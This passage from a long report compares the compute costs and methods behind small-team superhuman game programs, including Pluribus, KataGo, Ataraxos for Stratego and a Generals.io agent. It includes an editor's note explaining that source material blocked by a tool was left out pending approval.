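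Modicum is a cleaner comparison with Libratus because both played the same game. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours, and the whole program needed less than 0.1% of Libratus's computing and memory. Brown, Sandholm and Amos thought it was probably weaker than Libratus, so part of that reduction probably came from accepting weaker play.

Brown and Sandholm estimated that depth-limited search reduced the computing and memory needed for six-player poker by a factor of at least 100,000. They estimated gains of about threefold from discounting and about twofold from better pruning. These are informed guesses, as Brown and Sandholm did not run a full ablation of Pluribus. Poker involves so much luck that testing each part against humans would have been too expensive.

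### What $144 leaves out

The $144 covers only the final run, not earlier versions of the program, and nobody has published the total compute. Brown and Sandholm chose the blueprint's bet sizes by looking at which ones those earlier versions had used. Elias also helped during development by playing against the program and reporting its mistakes, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The $144 figure also leaves out the researchers' work. Sandholm's laboratory had worked on computer poker for more than 16 years, and its existing game-solving code made up most of Pluribus. Two of Sandholm's companies held exclusive licences to that code, and a new team without access to it would have had to write its own. The US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office funded the university research, and the blueprint run used Bridges, the supercomputer that had run Libratus.

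Facebook employed Brown as a research scientist while he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and the two organisations wrote the poker-specific code together. Facebook also paid the 13 professionals a total of $50,000, and Elias and Ferguson $6,000 between them. These payments alone were almost 400 times the cost of the blueprint.

Facebook AI nevertheless called Pluribus "powerful evidence" that modest resources can support cutting-edge research. That is fair with respect to computing. Even 100 trial runs as large as the final one would have cost about $14,000 at the same rate, which an ordinary research grant could cover. A large company did take part, but the central method came from Carnegie Mellon. Pluribus is therefore much better evidence than Libratus that a small group can achieve superhuman play without a lot of computing, as long as it has years of research and code to build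 on.

### Have later programs confirmed the low cost?

Modicum, developed at the same university a year before Pluribus, is still the closest confirmation. Outsiders can't simply rerun Pluribus, because its developers published pseudocode but withheld the program. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the developers feared it would disrupt online poker.

Later two-player programs have mostly been tested against Slumbot, which used about 250,000 core-hours to compute its strategy. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) describes a program with depth-limited search that beat Slumbot by more than 730 mbb per hand over about 20,000 hands. Slumbot would have lost only slightly more by folding every hand, so the program had probably found a specific flaw in its play. In *OpenHoldem* (2020), even a program that followed hand-written rules outperformed Slumbot. Beating Slumbot on a small budget is therefore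 weak evidence that such a budget is enough for superhuman play.

A stronger program came from the poker-training company GTO Wizard. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands in 2022. Like Pluribus, it calculates its strategy during play. But it learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play, so its result doesn't show that a small training run is enough.

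Language models can now play poker with no poker-specific training. *PokerSkill* (2026) gives a model written rules and reports results in the range of programs that compute equilibrium strategies. The extra preparation is very cheap, but only because somebody else has paid to train the model. Playing can also be expensive. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 cost $1,041 to play 5,000 hands at its highest reasoning setting, about seven times the price of Pluribus's blueprint, and it lost 160 mbb per hand.

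## KataGo: more learning from each self-play game

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, saved computing during training by learning more from each game it played against itself. Pluribus had saved it by preparing less and calculating more during play. In June 2019, KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and finished slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, which Facebook had trained on 2,000 GPUs. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) measured his main changes one at a time, which the developers of Chinook and Pluribus had not done.

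In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty intersection next to it. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

### The AlphaZero loop

KataGo builds on AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind had already reached superhuman strength in Go and chess. A neural network takes in a position and produces a policy and an estimate of who will win. Search improves on the network's first impression, and the network then learns to imitate the improved version:

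1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of hundreds of playouts. Each playout follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the average value of every move along the way.
2. The program chooses its move, favouring those that received the most playouts.
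3. After the game, the network trains on two targets for each position: how the search divided its playouts among the possible moves, and who won the game.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

At each step of a playout, the search picks the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V* is the average result found so far for a move, *P* is the policy's probability for that move, and *N* is the number of playouts the move has had. Suppose the search has done 100 playouts. Move A has a value of 0.50, a probability of 40% and 79 playouts, so its score is 0.50 + 0.055 = 0.555. Move B has a value of 0.45, a probability of 20% and 19 playouts, so its score is 0.45 + 0.11 = 0.56. The next playout goes to B. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search, so that the program sometimes tries moves it would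 normally ignore.

### Many quick moves and a few careful ones

A self-play game gives the policy something to learn from at every move, but it gives the value function only one result. The two also need different amounts of search. Short searches let the program finish more games, which gives the value function more results to learn from. But a short search rarely departs far from the network's first guess, so the policy learns little from it. AlphaZero used 800 playouts for every move, which was about right for the policy but wasteful for the value function.

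KataGo randomly varies how long it searches before each move. In the first two days of training, it gave a quarter of its moves 600 playouts and the rest 100, an average of 225, and used only the positions with the longer search as training examples. With the computing needed for one game at a constant 600 playouts a move, it could finish about 2.7 games and still get two-thirds as many policy examples as the one game would give. Wu later raised the two limits to 1,000 and 200.

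His second change concerns good moves that the network underrates. Noise may lead the search to try such a move, but if the first evaluation looks bad, the search drops it and never finds out what it was worth. KataGo therefore forces any move that has had a playout to receive at least

$$\sqrt{2\,P(c)\sum_{c'} N(c')}$$

of them. A move with a probability of 3%, noise included, gets at least six playouts out of 600.

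Most of these moves are bad, and in AlphaZero's scheme the network would learn to predict the playouts wasted on them. KataGo subtracts the forced playouts before training, unless the move proved good enough for the search to have chosen it anyway. This lets the program explore more without training the policy to favor bad moves.

### Seeing the whole board

AlphaZero's network consisted of convolutional layers, which combine each point on the board only with its neighboring points. If information travels one point per layer, it needs about 18 layers to cross the board, so the network uses much of its depth just passing information along.

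Distant parts of a Go board can affect each other. In a ko, the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rules make a player wait before recapturing. Players use the delay to make a threat elsewhere, so the right move in one corner can depend on which threats exist in the opposite one. The overall score also affects play across the whole board, because players who are ahead prefer simple, safe moves and those who are behind look for complications.

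Wu added global pooling to two or three of the network's 6 to 20 blocks. A pooling layer calculates the average and maximum of a feature over the whole board and makes the results available at every point. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu recalls that global pooling was one of the first things he tried, because a Go player can easily see why it would help. The general idea was already common in image recognition.

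### More to learn from each position

The network also predicts the opponent's reply. KataGo never uses this prediction to choose a move, and gives it only 15% of the weight of the main policy target in training. The program has to search the next position anyway, so learning from the opponent's reply takes almost no extra computation. Facebook researchers had used the same technique in an earlier Go program, Darkforest.

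The largest measured gain came from training the network to predict the winning margin and who would own each point at the end of the game. A network that loses by misjudging one corner normally learns only that it lost, so it needs many more games to learn which part of the board was responsible. With a separate prediction for each of the 361 points, the errors appear in the corner it misjudged. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had already tried predicting ownership, and a program called CGI had recently used similar targets while learning from existing games. Wu believed he was the first to publish their use in AlphaZero-style self-play. He suggests that, as a general rule, when a result is the sum of smaller results, a program should learn to predict those too.

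Finally, Wu gave the network some facts about Go as inputs, as Tesauro had done with backgammon, including the number of empty points next to each group, the areas that nobody can capture, and ladders, in which a player captures stones through a long series of forced moves. Ordinary code calculates these exactly, so the network doesn't have to use games and layers to learn to approximate them. Two small shortcuts also end finished games sooner.

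### The comparison with ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo used an average of about 27 V100s for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. At $2 per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's run would cost about $1.3 million and KataGo's about $25,000.

Wu then played three matches of 400 games between the finished programs on a single GPU.

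| Search per move | KataGo's wins | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds each | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds each, with a faster setting for ELF | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

KataGo won about 62% of the games overall, and its lead was statistically significant in every match. It was therefore at least as strong as ELF, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

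Wu made a rougher comparison with Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaZero that ran on volunteers' computers and took more than a year to reach the top level. KataGo needed about a tenth of the computing. Wu estimated part of Leela Zero's total because some of its data had disappeared. Bugs had slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training, but it had also learned from games played by ELF's stronger networks, and Wu didn't count the computing behind those games.

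He estimates that KataGo reached the level of a strong professional in under two days and was superhuman after seven and a half. By then it had used only about 190 GPU-days. These labels are approximate because they come from games against other programs.

### Where the factor of 50 came from

For the ablations, Wu ran ten training runs of about two days each. Five runs each left out one technique, and the other five replaced the random mixture of long and short searches with different fixed numbers of playouts per move. The random mixture beat all five fixed settings. The last column of the table shows how many times as long training takes without each technique.

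| Technique removed | Elo lost | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Random search length | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts with pruning | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |

Together they give

$$1.37 \times 1.25 \times 1.60 \times 1.30 \times 1.65 \times 1.55 \approx 9.1$$

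The first four techniques could work in many games, and their factors multiply to about 3.6, while the last two depend on Go and have a combined factor of about 2.6. So a good part of KataGo's efficiency comes from knowledge of Go, even though it started from random play and used no human games. Multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques' effects don't overlap, which Wu did not test by removing several techniques at once.

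That leaves a factor of five or six unexplained. Wu attributes part of it to the short ablation runs, which stopped while several techniques were still becoming more useful. For this to explain the whole gap, each of the six factors would have to be about a third larger, which is possible but seems unlikely. He attributes another part to differences in infrastructure and implementation, but he lacked the resources to rebuild Facebook's system and check.

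Inefficient use of the hardware is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Wu also compared the runs by how many times each program used its network, adjusted for network size, and the gap was still a factor of about 50.

The two programs' different settings are a more plausible explanation. ELF used 1,600 playouts for every self-play move, about four to seven times KataGo's average, and Wu's ablations used no more than 600. KataGo also began with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved, an idea borrowed from Leela Zero. Wu didn't test this in an ablation, but by Wu's own formula for estimating computation, playing all the same games with the full-sized network would have taken roughly 1.6 times as much computing.

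Bugs can matter just as much. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier version of KataGo trained for a week on slightly more hardware. After some major bug fixes and minor optimizations, the 19-day run surpassed it in just over three days. This cut the training time by more than half, a larger improvement than any factor in the table.

### Why the gains were still available

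Wu partly credits DeepMind's researchers for his success. They wanted to show that a simple, general method could beat the older Go programs without help, so they deliberately left out refinements, including many they probably knew about. Other people then concluded that refinements were useless. In the Go Magic interview, Wu calls the result "low-hanging fruit that had specifically been left unpicked". New ideas in computer Go usually fail, but for a while after AlphaZero many worked.

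KataGo's 50-fold saving in computation reflects less badly on large laboratories than it seems to, because Facebook set out to reproduce AlphaZero and so inherited its plain design. Only KataGo's developer had tried hard to make the method efficient, so the comparison doesn't show how little computation Facebook would have needed if it had aimed for efficiency.

Some of Wu's ideas have since proved useful in chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program from scratch on eight GPUs in two and a half days. With 100,000 playouts per move, it reached a rating of about 3,250 on a scale based on restricted versions of the leading chess program Stockfish. Braun kept Wu's forced playouts with pruning, global pooling and prediction of the next move's search result.

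But random search lengths did not help in chess. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their outcomes are often clearer, so the value function was already learning well enough. The quick searches took 43% of the search effort, and Braun couldn't show that the extra games made up for the lost training positions. The technique removes a waste that is large in Go but apparently small in chess, although Wu had reasonably classed it as a general improvement.

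### A trading firm's computers

Wu worked at the trading firm Jane Street and, during the busiest periods, often spent another 30 to 40 hours a week on the program. He could test many ideas about search at home, but others needed at least part of a real self-play run. Jane Street's *Accelerating self play learning in Go* credits the firm with supporting a series of short runs and a longer one. The firm later supported some of the larger runs.

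The 1.4 GPU-years cover only the final run. The ten ablation runs took about 380 GPU-days if they used the same machines as the first two days of the final run, and the earlier one-week run took about 200. With the final run's 513, the total is about 1,100 GPU-days, or about $50,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The short test runs would add more, but Wu writes that he could do only a limited number of them and mostly guessed the weights of the new training targets. The whole project probably still cost less than many research grants.

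KataGo was therefore a small project by every measure except how much it drew on earlier results. Its training loop came from AlphaZero, and several of its refinements came from other Go projects. Because DeepMind had published the central method first, KataGo does not meet the third condition for a counterexample to the big-team explanation. It is much better evidence about how long a large laboratory's cost advantage lasts. Within about two years of AlphaZero's first publication, one person could match a replication that had taken 74 GPU-years, using an amount of computing that a medium-sized company can spare.

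### What the later compute bought

Wu soon had access to more machines. His next run lasted about five months and ended in June 2020. According to the KataGo project's notes, KataGo was comparable to ELF after about 14 days, started to match or pass Leela Zero after about 40, and ended several hundred Elo above it. Towards the end, Wu added a little data from outside self-play. The project found that such data wasn't necessary for top-level play but made the program more useful for analysing human games.

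Volunteers took over in November 2020. By April 2024, 1,092 people had contributed 59.7 million training games to the KataGo website, 14 times as many as in the 19-day run. Training a later version of the program took more than 15,000 GPU-days, or over 41 GPU-years. That is about 30 times the 1.4 GPU-years of the 19-day run and more than half of what ELF used.

The extra training made KataGo much stronger than other programs. Early in the volunteer run, the new networks already won more than 80% or 90% of their games against various older opponents, even with far less computing per move. But if a run needs only about 190 GPU-days to become superhuman, nearly 99% of the 15,000 GPU-days went into improving a program that no person could beat on even terms in ordinary play.

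Network designs have also kept improving. In April 2026 two contributors, hzy and ZhiziGo, supplied a large new network that the project described as very strong. By September the volunteers were training transformer networks, which, according to the KataGo site, were learning quickly but were probably not yet as strong as they should be. It is hard to separate the effect of these changes from that of more computing, partly because the project rarely has the resources to repeat a run. Wu says he often gets only one attempt and can't test the alternatives.

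### Circular groups

More self-play did not remove KataGo's best-known weakness. A research group found that the program misjudges positions in which a chain of stones forms a loop. It can fail to detect that the stones inside the loop are safe or are about to capture the loop. Nearly every other Go program tested had the same problem.

Wu thinks the cause is that the network has seen very few such groups in self-play and applies rules of thumb it learned from ordinary ones. A group is safe if it has two eyes, empty points inside it that the opponent can't fill. An apparent eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But when a group forms a loop, two eyes that look false by this test can both be real. People also find this confusing at first but soon understand it once somebody explains it.

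The developers dealt with this by creating positions with circular groups by hand and adding them to the training data. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But groups can interact in so many ways that it still misjudges some combinations, and Wu considers the basic problem unsolved.

Wu had seen something similar with a famous Go problem from the early 1700s, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*. It involves a huge group that looks easy to capture but can't safely be taken yet, and ordinary versions of KataGo played it very badly. Wu trained a version that started every game from that position, and it was suggesting interesting new moves about halfway through a week of training. In both cases, a modest number of the right positions helped more than many more normal games.

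### The handicap match with Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 KataGo played three official games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts this advantage at about 17 points.

Shin lost the first game badly but won the second by 4.5 points. That made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he also won the third, by 11.5 points. He mostly avoided fights and tried to protect his lead. Nothing in these reports suggests that he used circular groups.

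The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move once they ran out. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

KataGo is still superhuman despite this result, because players give a two-stone handicap only to weaker opponents. In the two games it lost, it made up roughly 13 and 6 points of the 17-point handicap. Before the match, KataGo had dominated professionals at the same handicap, and many people in the Go world thought that even one win would be a good result for Shin.

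Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest it is smaller than KataGo's huge lead over older programs might imply. After seven years and at least 30 times more training, KataGo could still lose to the best human player if he had two extra stones and enough time to think. There may not be many points left to gain over someone who plays as well as Shin.

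## Stratego and Generals.io: fast simulators and simple self-play

KataGo improved a method that DeepMind had already taken past human level. DeepMind also went first in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but its program DeepNash, published in 2022, fell short of the best players. In November 2025, five researchers at American universities published Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. Three researchers in Prague then used similar training for Generals.io, an online strategy game, using only four GPUs for a week.

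### Too many hidden arrangements

Each Stratego player has 40 pieces and arranges them in secret on the nearest four rows of a 10 × 10 board. One piece is the flag, six are bombs, and the other 33 can move and have various ranks. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Capturing the flag wins the game.

Since many pieces are identical, the number of ways to arrange one side is

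$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,(4!)^3\,3!\,2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}$$

DeepStack and Pluribus could consider all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards at each decision, but no computer could do that for Stratego's 10³³ arrangements. Stratego games are also long. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the DeepNash paper, puts the game tree at about 10⁵³⁵ positions, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go.

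### DeepNash

According to Google DeepMind (2022), earlier Stratego programs had struggled to get beyond amateur level. DeepNash, the work of 34 authors, is a neural network that chooses moves directly, without search. It learned through self-play from a random start.

Ordinary self-play works badly in games with hidden information because the strategies can cycle. If a program often hides its flag in a corner, its copy learns to attack corners, so the program moves the flag to the centre. The copy then learns to attack the centre, which makes the corner attractive again. Each change helps against the current opponent, but neither player gets closer to an equilibrium strategy.

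DeepNash's answer was a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy. Reduce a player's reward for taking an action more often than the reference does, and give the opponent the same amount.
2. Train by self-play with these altered rewards until the policy settles.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference and start again.

The penalty reduces the reward for an action by η ln(π/π_ref), where π is the action's current probability, π_ref is its reference probability and η sets the penalty's strength. With η at 0.2, doubling an action's probability from 25% to 50% lowers its reward by 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, where a win is worth 1. The penalty slows the policy's changes enough for it to settle. Changing the reference then removes most of the distortion the penalty caused.

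DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on Gravon, a public Stratego site, and ranked third there. That ranking is good evidence of expert play, but it depends on who plays on the site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that Stratego was one of the few classical games to have attracted training budgets in the millions of dollars, and the only one of those in which AI had not matched top humans.

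### Pulling the policy towards a fixed point

Ataraxos also used regularised self-play, but with a simpler rule called magnetic mirror descent. After each round of play, it changes the probability of action *a* to

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the action's average result and η is now the step size. The policy ρ is a fixed reference, such as choosing at random, and α is the strength of the pull towards it.

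Matching pennies shows why the pull matters. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins a point if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. At equilibrium both choose heads half the time. If they start slightly away from that and both use the rule, each step multiplies their distance from equilibrium by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

With a step size of 0.1 and no pull, the factor is 1.005, so the players circle the equilibrium and drift slowly outwards. A pull of 0.2 lowers the factor to 0.985, and they spiral in. A pull of only 0.01 lowers it to 1.004, so they still drift outwards.

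So a weaker pull needs smaller steps. But a strong pull keeps the program away from the equilibrium, because in most games the equilibrium isn't the reference policy. The obvious compromise is to start with a strong pull and large steps and reduce both during training. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that Ataraxos's developers considered the exact schedules for these reductions critical.

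Game theorists had developed more elaborate ways to avoid cycles, such as training against an average of past opponents or a growing collection of them. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a project that compared these specialised methods with generic policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Over more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods failed to outperform the generic ones. Four of Ataraxos's five authors worked on that comparison, so the Generals.io result, from a separate group, is useful support.

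### A small budget after a large one

Ataraxos combined this training with search during play, which DeepNash did not use. Sokota and colleagues describe the result as "vastly superhuman" and put the cost at a few thousand dollars. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. ABC Color's *Un modelo de IA se impone a los mejores jugadores* (2026) reported that the program had beaten the best human players.

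This makes Stratego the strongest counterexample to the big-team explanation among the games. No large laboratory had tried checkers, so nobody can say how quickly one would have succeeded, and in Go the large laboratory succeeded first. In Stratego, a famous laboratory with 34 authors and a large budget published its best result, but five people completed the last stage. Their success is hard to attribute to large laboratories neglecting the game.

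One could reasonably defend the big-team explanation by pointing out that the five researchers had newer chips and could read DeepNash's paper. The paper had shown that regularised self-play could produce an expert Stratego player without human games. That was far from obvious beforehand, and a team that knows an approach can work will waste less time on others.

The chips probably explain only a small part of the difference in cost. If "millions" means at least $2 million and "a few thousand" means less than $10,000, the ratio is at least 200. Even if a dollar bought five times as much computation in 2025 as it had for DeepNash, better methods and more efficient code would have to account for the remaining factor of 40. This is a rough bound, and it doesn't separate the effect of the methods from that of the code.

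It is harder to dismiss the possibility that Ataraxos's small team benefited from DeepNash's published lessons. But DeepNash did not use search, partly because, as Google DeepMind explained, the usual kind could not scale to Stratego, so the small team had to find a way to make search work. Ataraxos's training rule also came from earlier work by some of its developers and did not depend on DeepNash.

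DeepMind's work is one point in favour of large teams, since Stratego programs had been stuck at amateur level until that single project took them to expert level. A small group made the next sudden jump.

### Generals.io

Generals.io is a real-time game on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Each player starts with one cell, the general, and wins by capturing the other player's general. The general and any castles the player captures each produce one army unit every other turn. Each cell a player owns also gains one unit every 50 turns. A turn lasts half a second, and both players move at the same time.

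Players can see only their own cells and adjacent cells. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each player has in total, but not where. If an opponent's land stops growing while their army keeps growing, an attack may be coming.

The game has a few thousand active players and has attracted little academic research. For years its best program was Human.exe, a hand-written bot that checks about thirty plans in a fixed order and plays the first that applies.

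Straka and Schmid's first learning program, from 2025, was good but not superhuman. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka's account of the project, describes how the program first learned to imitate 16,320 games between strong players, which took it to about 150th place on the public ranking. Self-play then raised it to the top 100, but it always settled on the same aggressive style, which patient opponents could beat.

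Straka and Schmid then added rewards during the game for gaining land, units and castles, and had the program play against a small pool of its earlier versions. The program reached the top 25 and won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe.

### Training with less help

The 2026 program dropped the human games, the extra rewards and the pool. It starts from random play, trains only against its current version, and receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the large-budget programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, had trained partly against earlier versions of themselves.

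With such a sparse reward, the program has almost nothing to learn from at first, because two random players on a full-sized board almost never find each other's generals. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart. Whenever the program won at least 60% of 512 games against a random player, they increased the distance, in five stages, up to the 17 to 28 steps of the full game.

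Each round of training then works like this:

1. The program plays 512 games at a time on each GPU, for 512 turns.
2. For every move, it calculates the advantage: how much better or worse the move turned out than the value function had expected.
3. It keeps the quarter of the moves with the largest advantages in either direction and discards the rest.
4. It raises the probability of the moves that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

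A standard algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization limits the changes in the last step. Once a move's probability has risen or fallen by a fifth, for example from 10% to 12%, the program gains nothing by pushing it further in that round. Training also rewards some randomness, which stops the program from settling on a narrow strategy too early.

The program that plays people doesn't use the latest network. It uses a running average of the weights,

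$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

where θ stands for the network's weights after round *t*. This covers roughly the last thousand rounds. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average smooths out sudden changes and preserves skills against styles that the latest version no longer meets. They took both the averaging and the discarding of moves from Ataraxos.

### Two months on the public ranking

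The program played on the public ranking from 8 April to 8 June 2026 without further training. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, though its games against the strongest opponents are a better measure of its level.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |
| All people rated 100 or above | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
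| Human.exe | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| The 2025 program | 22 | 1 | 95.7% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu share the highest rating any human player reached in those two months, and the community regards Mithraaaa as the best player ever. The records against them include 15 games played after 8 June. A win rate of 73.8% corresponds to a lead of about 180 Elo points, and 64% to about 100.

The result against Mithraaaa is very unlikely to be luck. Mithraaaa, a top player, also had 256 chances to find a weakness in an opponent that never changed. The result against shimatetsu is weaker evidence, with a one-tailed P value of 0.032. A two-tailed test would give about 0.065.

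Straka and colleagues also recalculated every player's Elo rating from all 173,776 ranked games in the period. The program led by 137 to 156 points, depending on how quickly the ratings responded to new results. When ratings reflected about the last 40 games, the calculated chance that another player was at least as good was 0.3%. When they reflected only about the last ten, it was 25%, because a few lucky results can then raise a player's rating a lot.

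These results are strong evidence of superhuman play, but some of the advantage may come from speed. The program needed about 32 milliseconds per move on an ordinary laptop, while a person has to read the board, decide and press a key within half a second. We can't tell from these matches how the program would do against people who had time to think.

### What the experiments found

Discarding moves sped up training but did not clearly make each game more useful. Straka and colleagues trained five networks at each of four settings, giving each network 24 hours on one GPU, and then had the networks play each other.

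| Share of moves kept | Rounds completed | Average Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 ± 88 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 ± 26 |
| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 ± 38 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 ± 13 |

The ± figures are standard errors. In many positions the result is already decided, so the moves have advantages near zero and the network learns little from them. Skipping them cuts a round from about 20 seconds to 9. Keeping a quarter of the moves gave the best average but the least reliable results, with one of its five networks finishing below every network trained on all the moves.

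Averaging the weights takes almost no compute. For the first few thousand rounds it made the program weaker, because the average still contained a lot of the untrained network. From round 4,000 on, the averaged version was stronger at every test in all three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points. By round 39,000 the lead had shrunk to 32 points.

The extra rewards that the 2026 program dropped would have helped at first. In a separate experiment, Straka and colleagues rewarded four networks for increasing their share of the units and land, and four others only for the final result. Each bonus was the rise in a score based on the ratio between the two players' totals. Going from equal armies to a 25% lead, for example, earned about 0.14. Because the score returns to zero at the end of the game, the bonuses can change how quickly the program finds the best strategy, but not which strategy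 is best.

After 24 hours, the networks with bonuses were 150 Elo points ahead. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and two of the four pairs were level. The final program trained on about ten times as many turns, and Straka and colleagues expect that the gap would have narrowed further. If they are right, the hand-designed rewards of 2025 were a substitute for computing power that the team didn't yet have. This fits Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson", though at the scale of four GPUs.

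The schedules for reducing the step size and the reward for randomness seemed to matter less than they had in Stratego. Three different schedules gave similar results, but with only one run of each, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

### How much the simulator helped

The 2025 program had learned slowly because its simulator ran on CPUs and couldn't produce games fast enough. For the new program, Straka and colleagues rewrote the game so that the simulator, the network and the training all ran on the GPU. They checked the new simulator by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and every cell matched the official game on every turn.

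They measured the old and new simulators on the same machine, which makes it possible to separate better code from better hardware.

| Simulator | Hardware | Turns per second |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 64-thread processor node | 8,800 |
| New | The same node | 684,000 |
| New | One H200 GPU | 42.8 million |

Better code made the simulator 78 times as fast, and moving it to the GPU added another factor of about 63, for a total speedup of about 4,900 times.

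The program could not use most of that speed. Its final training run covered about 40 billion turns, or 66,000 a second over seven days. At top speed, one GPU could simulate that many turns in about 16 minutes. Running and training the network took up the rest of the week. The old simulator would have needed about 52 days to simulate the same number of turns on that node. The new simulator therefore removed a serious bottleneck, though a tenfold speedup would have removed most of it.

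### Cost and credit

The final run used four H200 GPUs for seven days, or 672 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate used for KataGo, that is about $1,300. Straka and colleagues also reported how much computing their experiments used, which few of the other teams did.

| Use | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final program | 672 | $1,344 |
| Tests of training schedules | 2,016 | $4,032 |
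| Tests of discarding moves | 480 | $960 |
| Tests of extra rewards | 382 | $764 |
| Total | 3,550 | $7,100 |

The final run was 19% of this total, not far from the 24% for Libratus's blueprint. The list leaves out development runs, so the final run's real share was lower. An ordinary research grant would cover the project even if it cost several times as much.

The team took its learning algorithm from OpenAI and two of its most useful refinements from Ataraxos. But Ataraxos was also the work of a small group, and no large laboratory had built a strong Generals.io program. The result therefore qualifies as a counterexample, though a weaker one than Stratego, because hardly anyone had worked seriously on the game before and a large team might have beaten the best human players just as cheaply.

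---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I did not use S2, the full text of the Ataraxos paper. The researcher reported that the tool blocked the paper's Nature page with an instruction not to look for it at another address, and asked you to confirm the use of S2. I found no confirmation.

I based the Ataraxos passages on the abstract (S5), S1, S4 and general knowledge of the training rule. I therefore left out the Niemeijer score, the GPU time and dollar figures for Ataraxos and DeepNash, and the details of the setup network, hidden-piece model and Stratego simulator. The figures in your brief remain unconfirmed. If you approve S2, the omitted material can go in.

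## Small-team results in weather forecasting, protein structure and mathematics

The Generals.io program could play the best human on a public ranking, but a scientific program has to beat the best earlier method. In weather forecasting, that was the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In protein structure prediction, it is the leading program at the CASP contest. In mathematics, it is the best published result, and a computer can often check within seconds whether a new result is better.

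DeepMind worked on all three, so each field also shows whether a small group got there before or after a large laboratory.

### A weather forecaster trained on one GPU

Weather services divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and use supercomputers to solve the equations of physics in short time steps. In February 2022, Ryan Keisler published *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, a single-author paper describing a program that learned from past records to predict the weather step by step. He trained the final version in 5.5 days on one GPU, for about $370.

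The program describes the atmosphere with six quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, at 13 levels above each point of a one-degree grid. That makes about 5 million numbers. To predict them six hours ahead, it works in three stages:

1. The encoder passes the data from the grid to a coarser mesh of 5,882 points, each of which collects information from the grid points around it.
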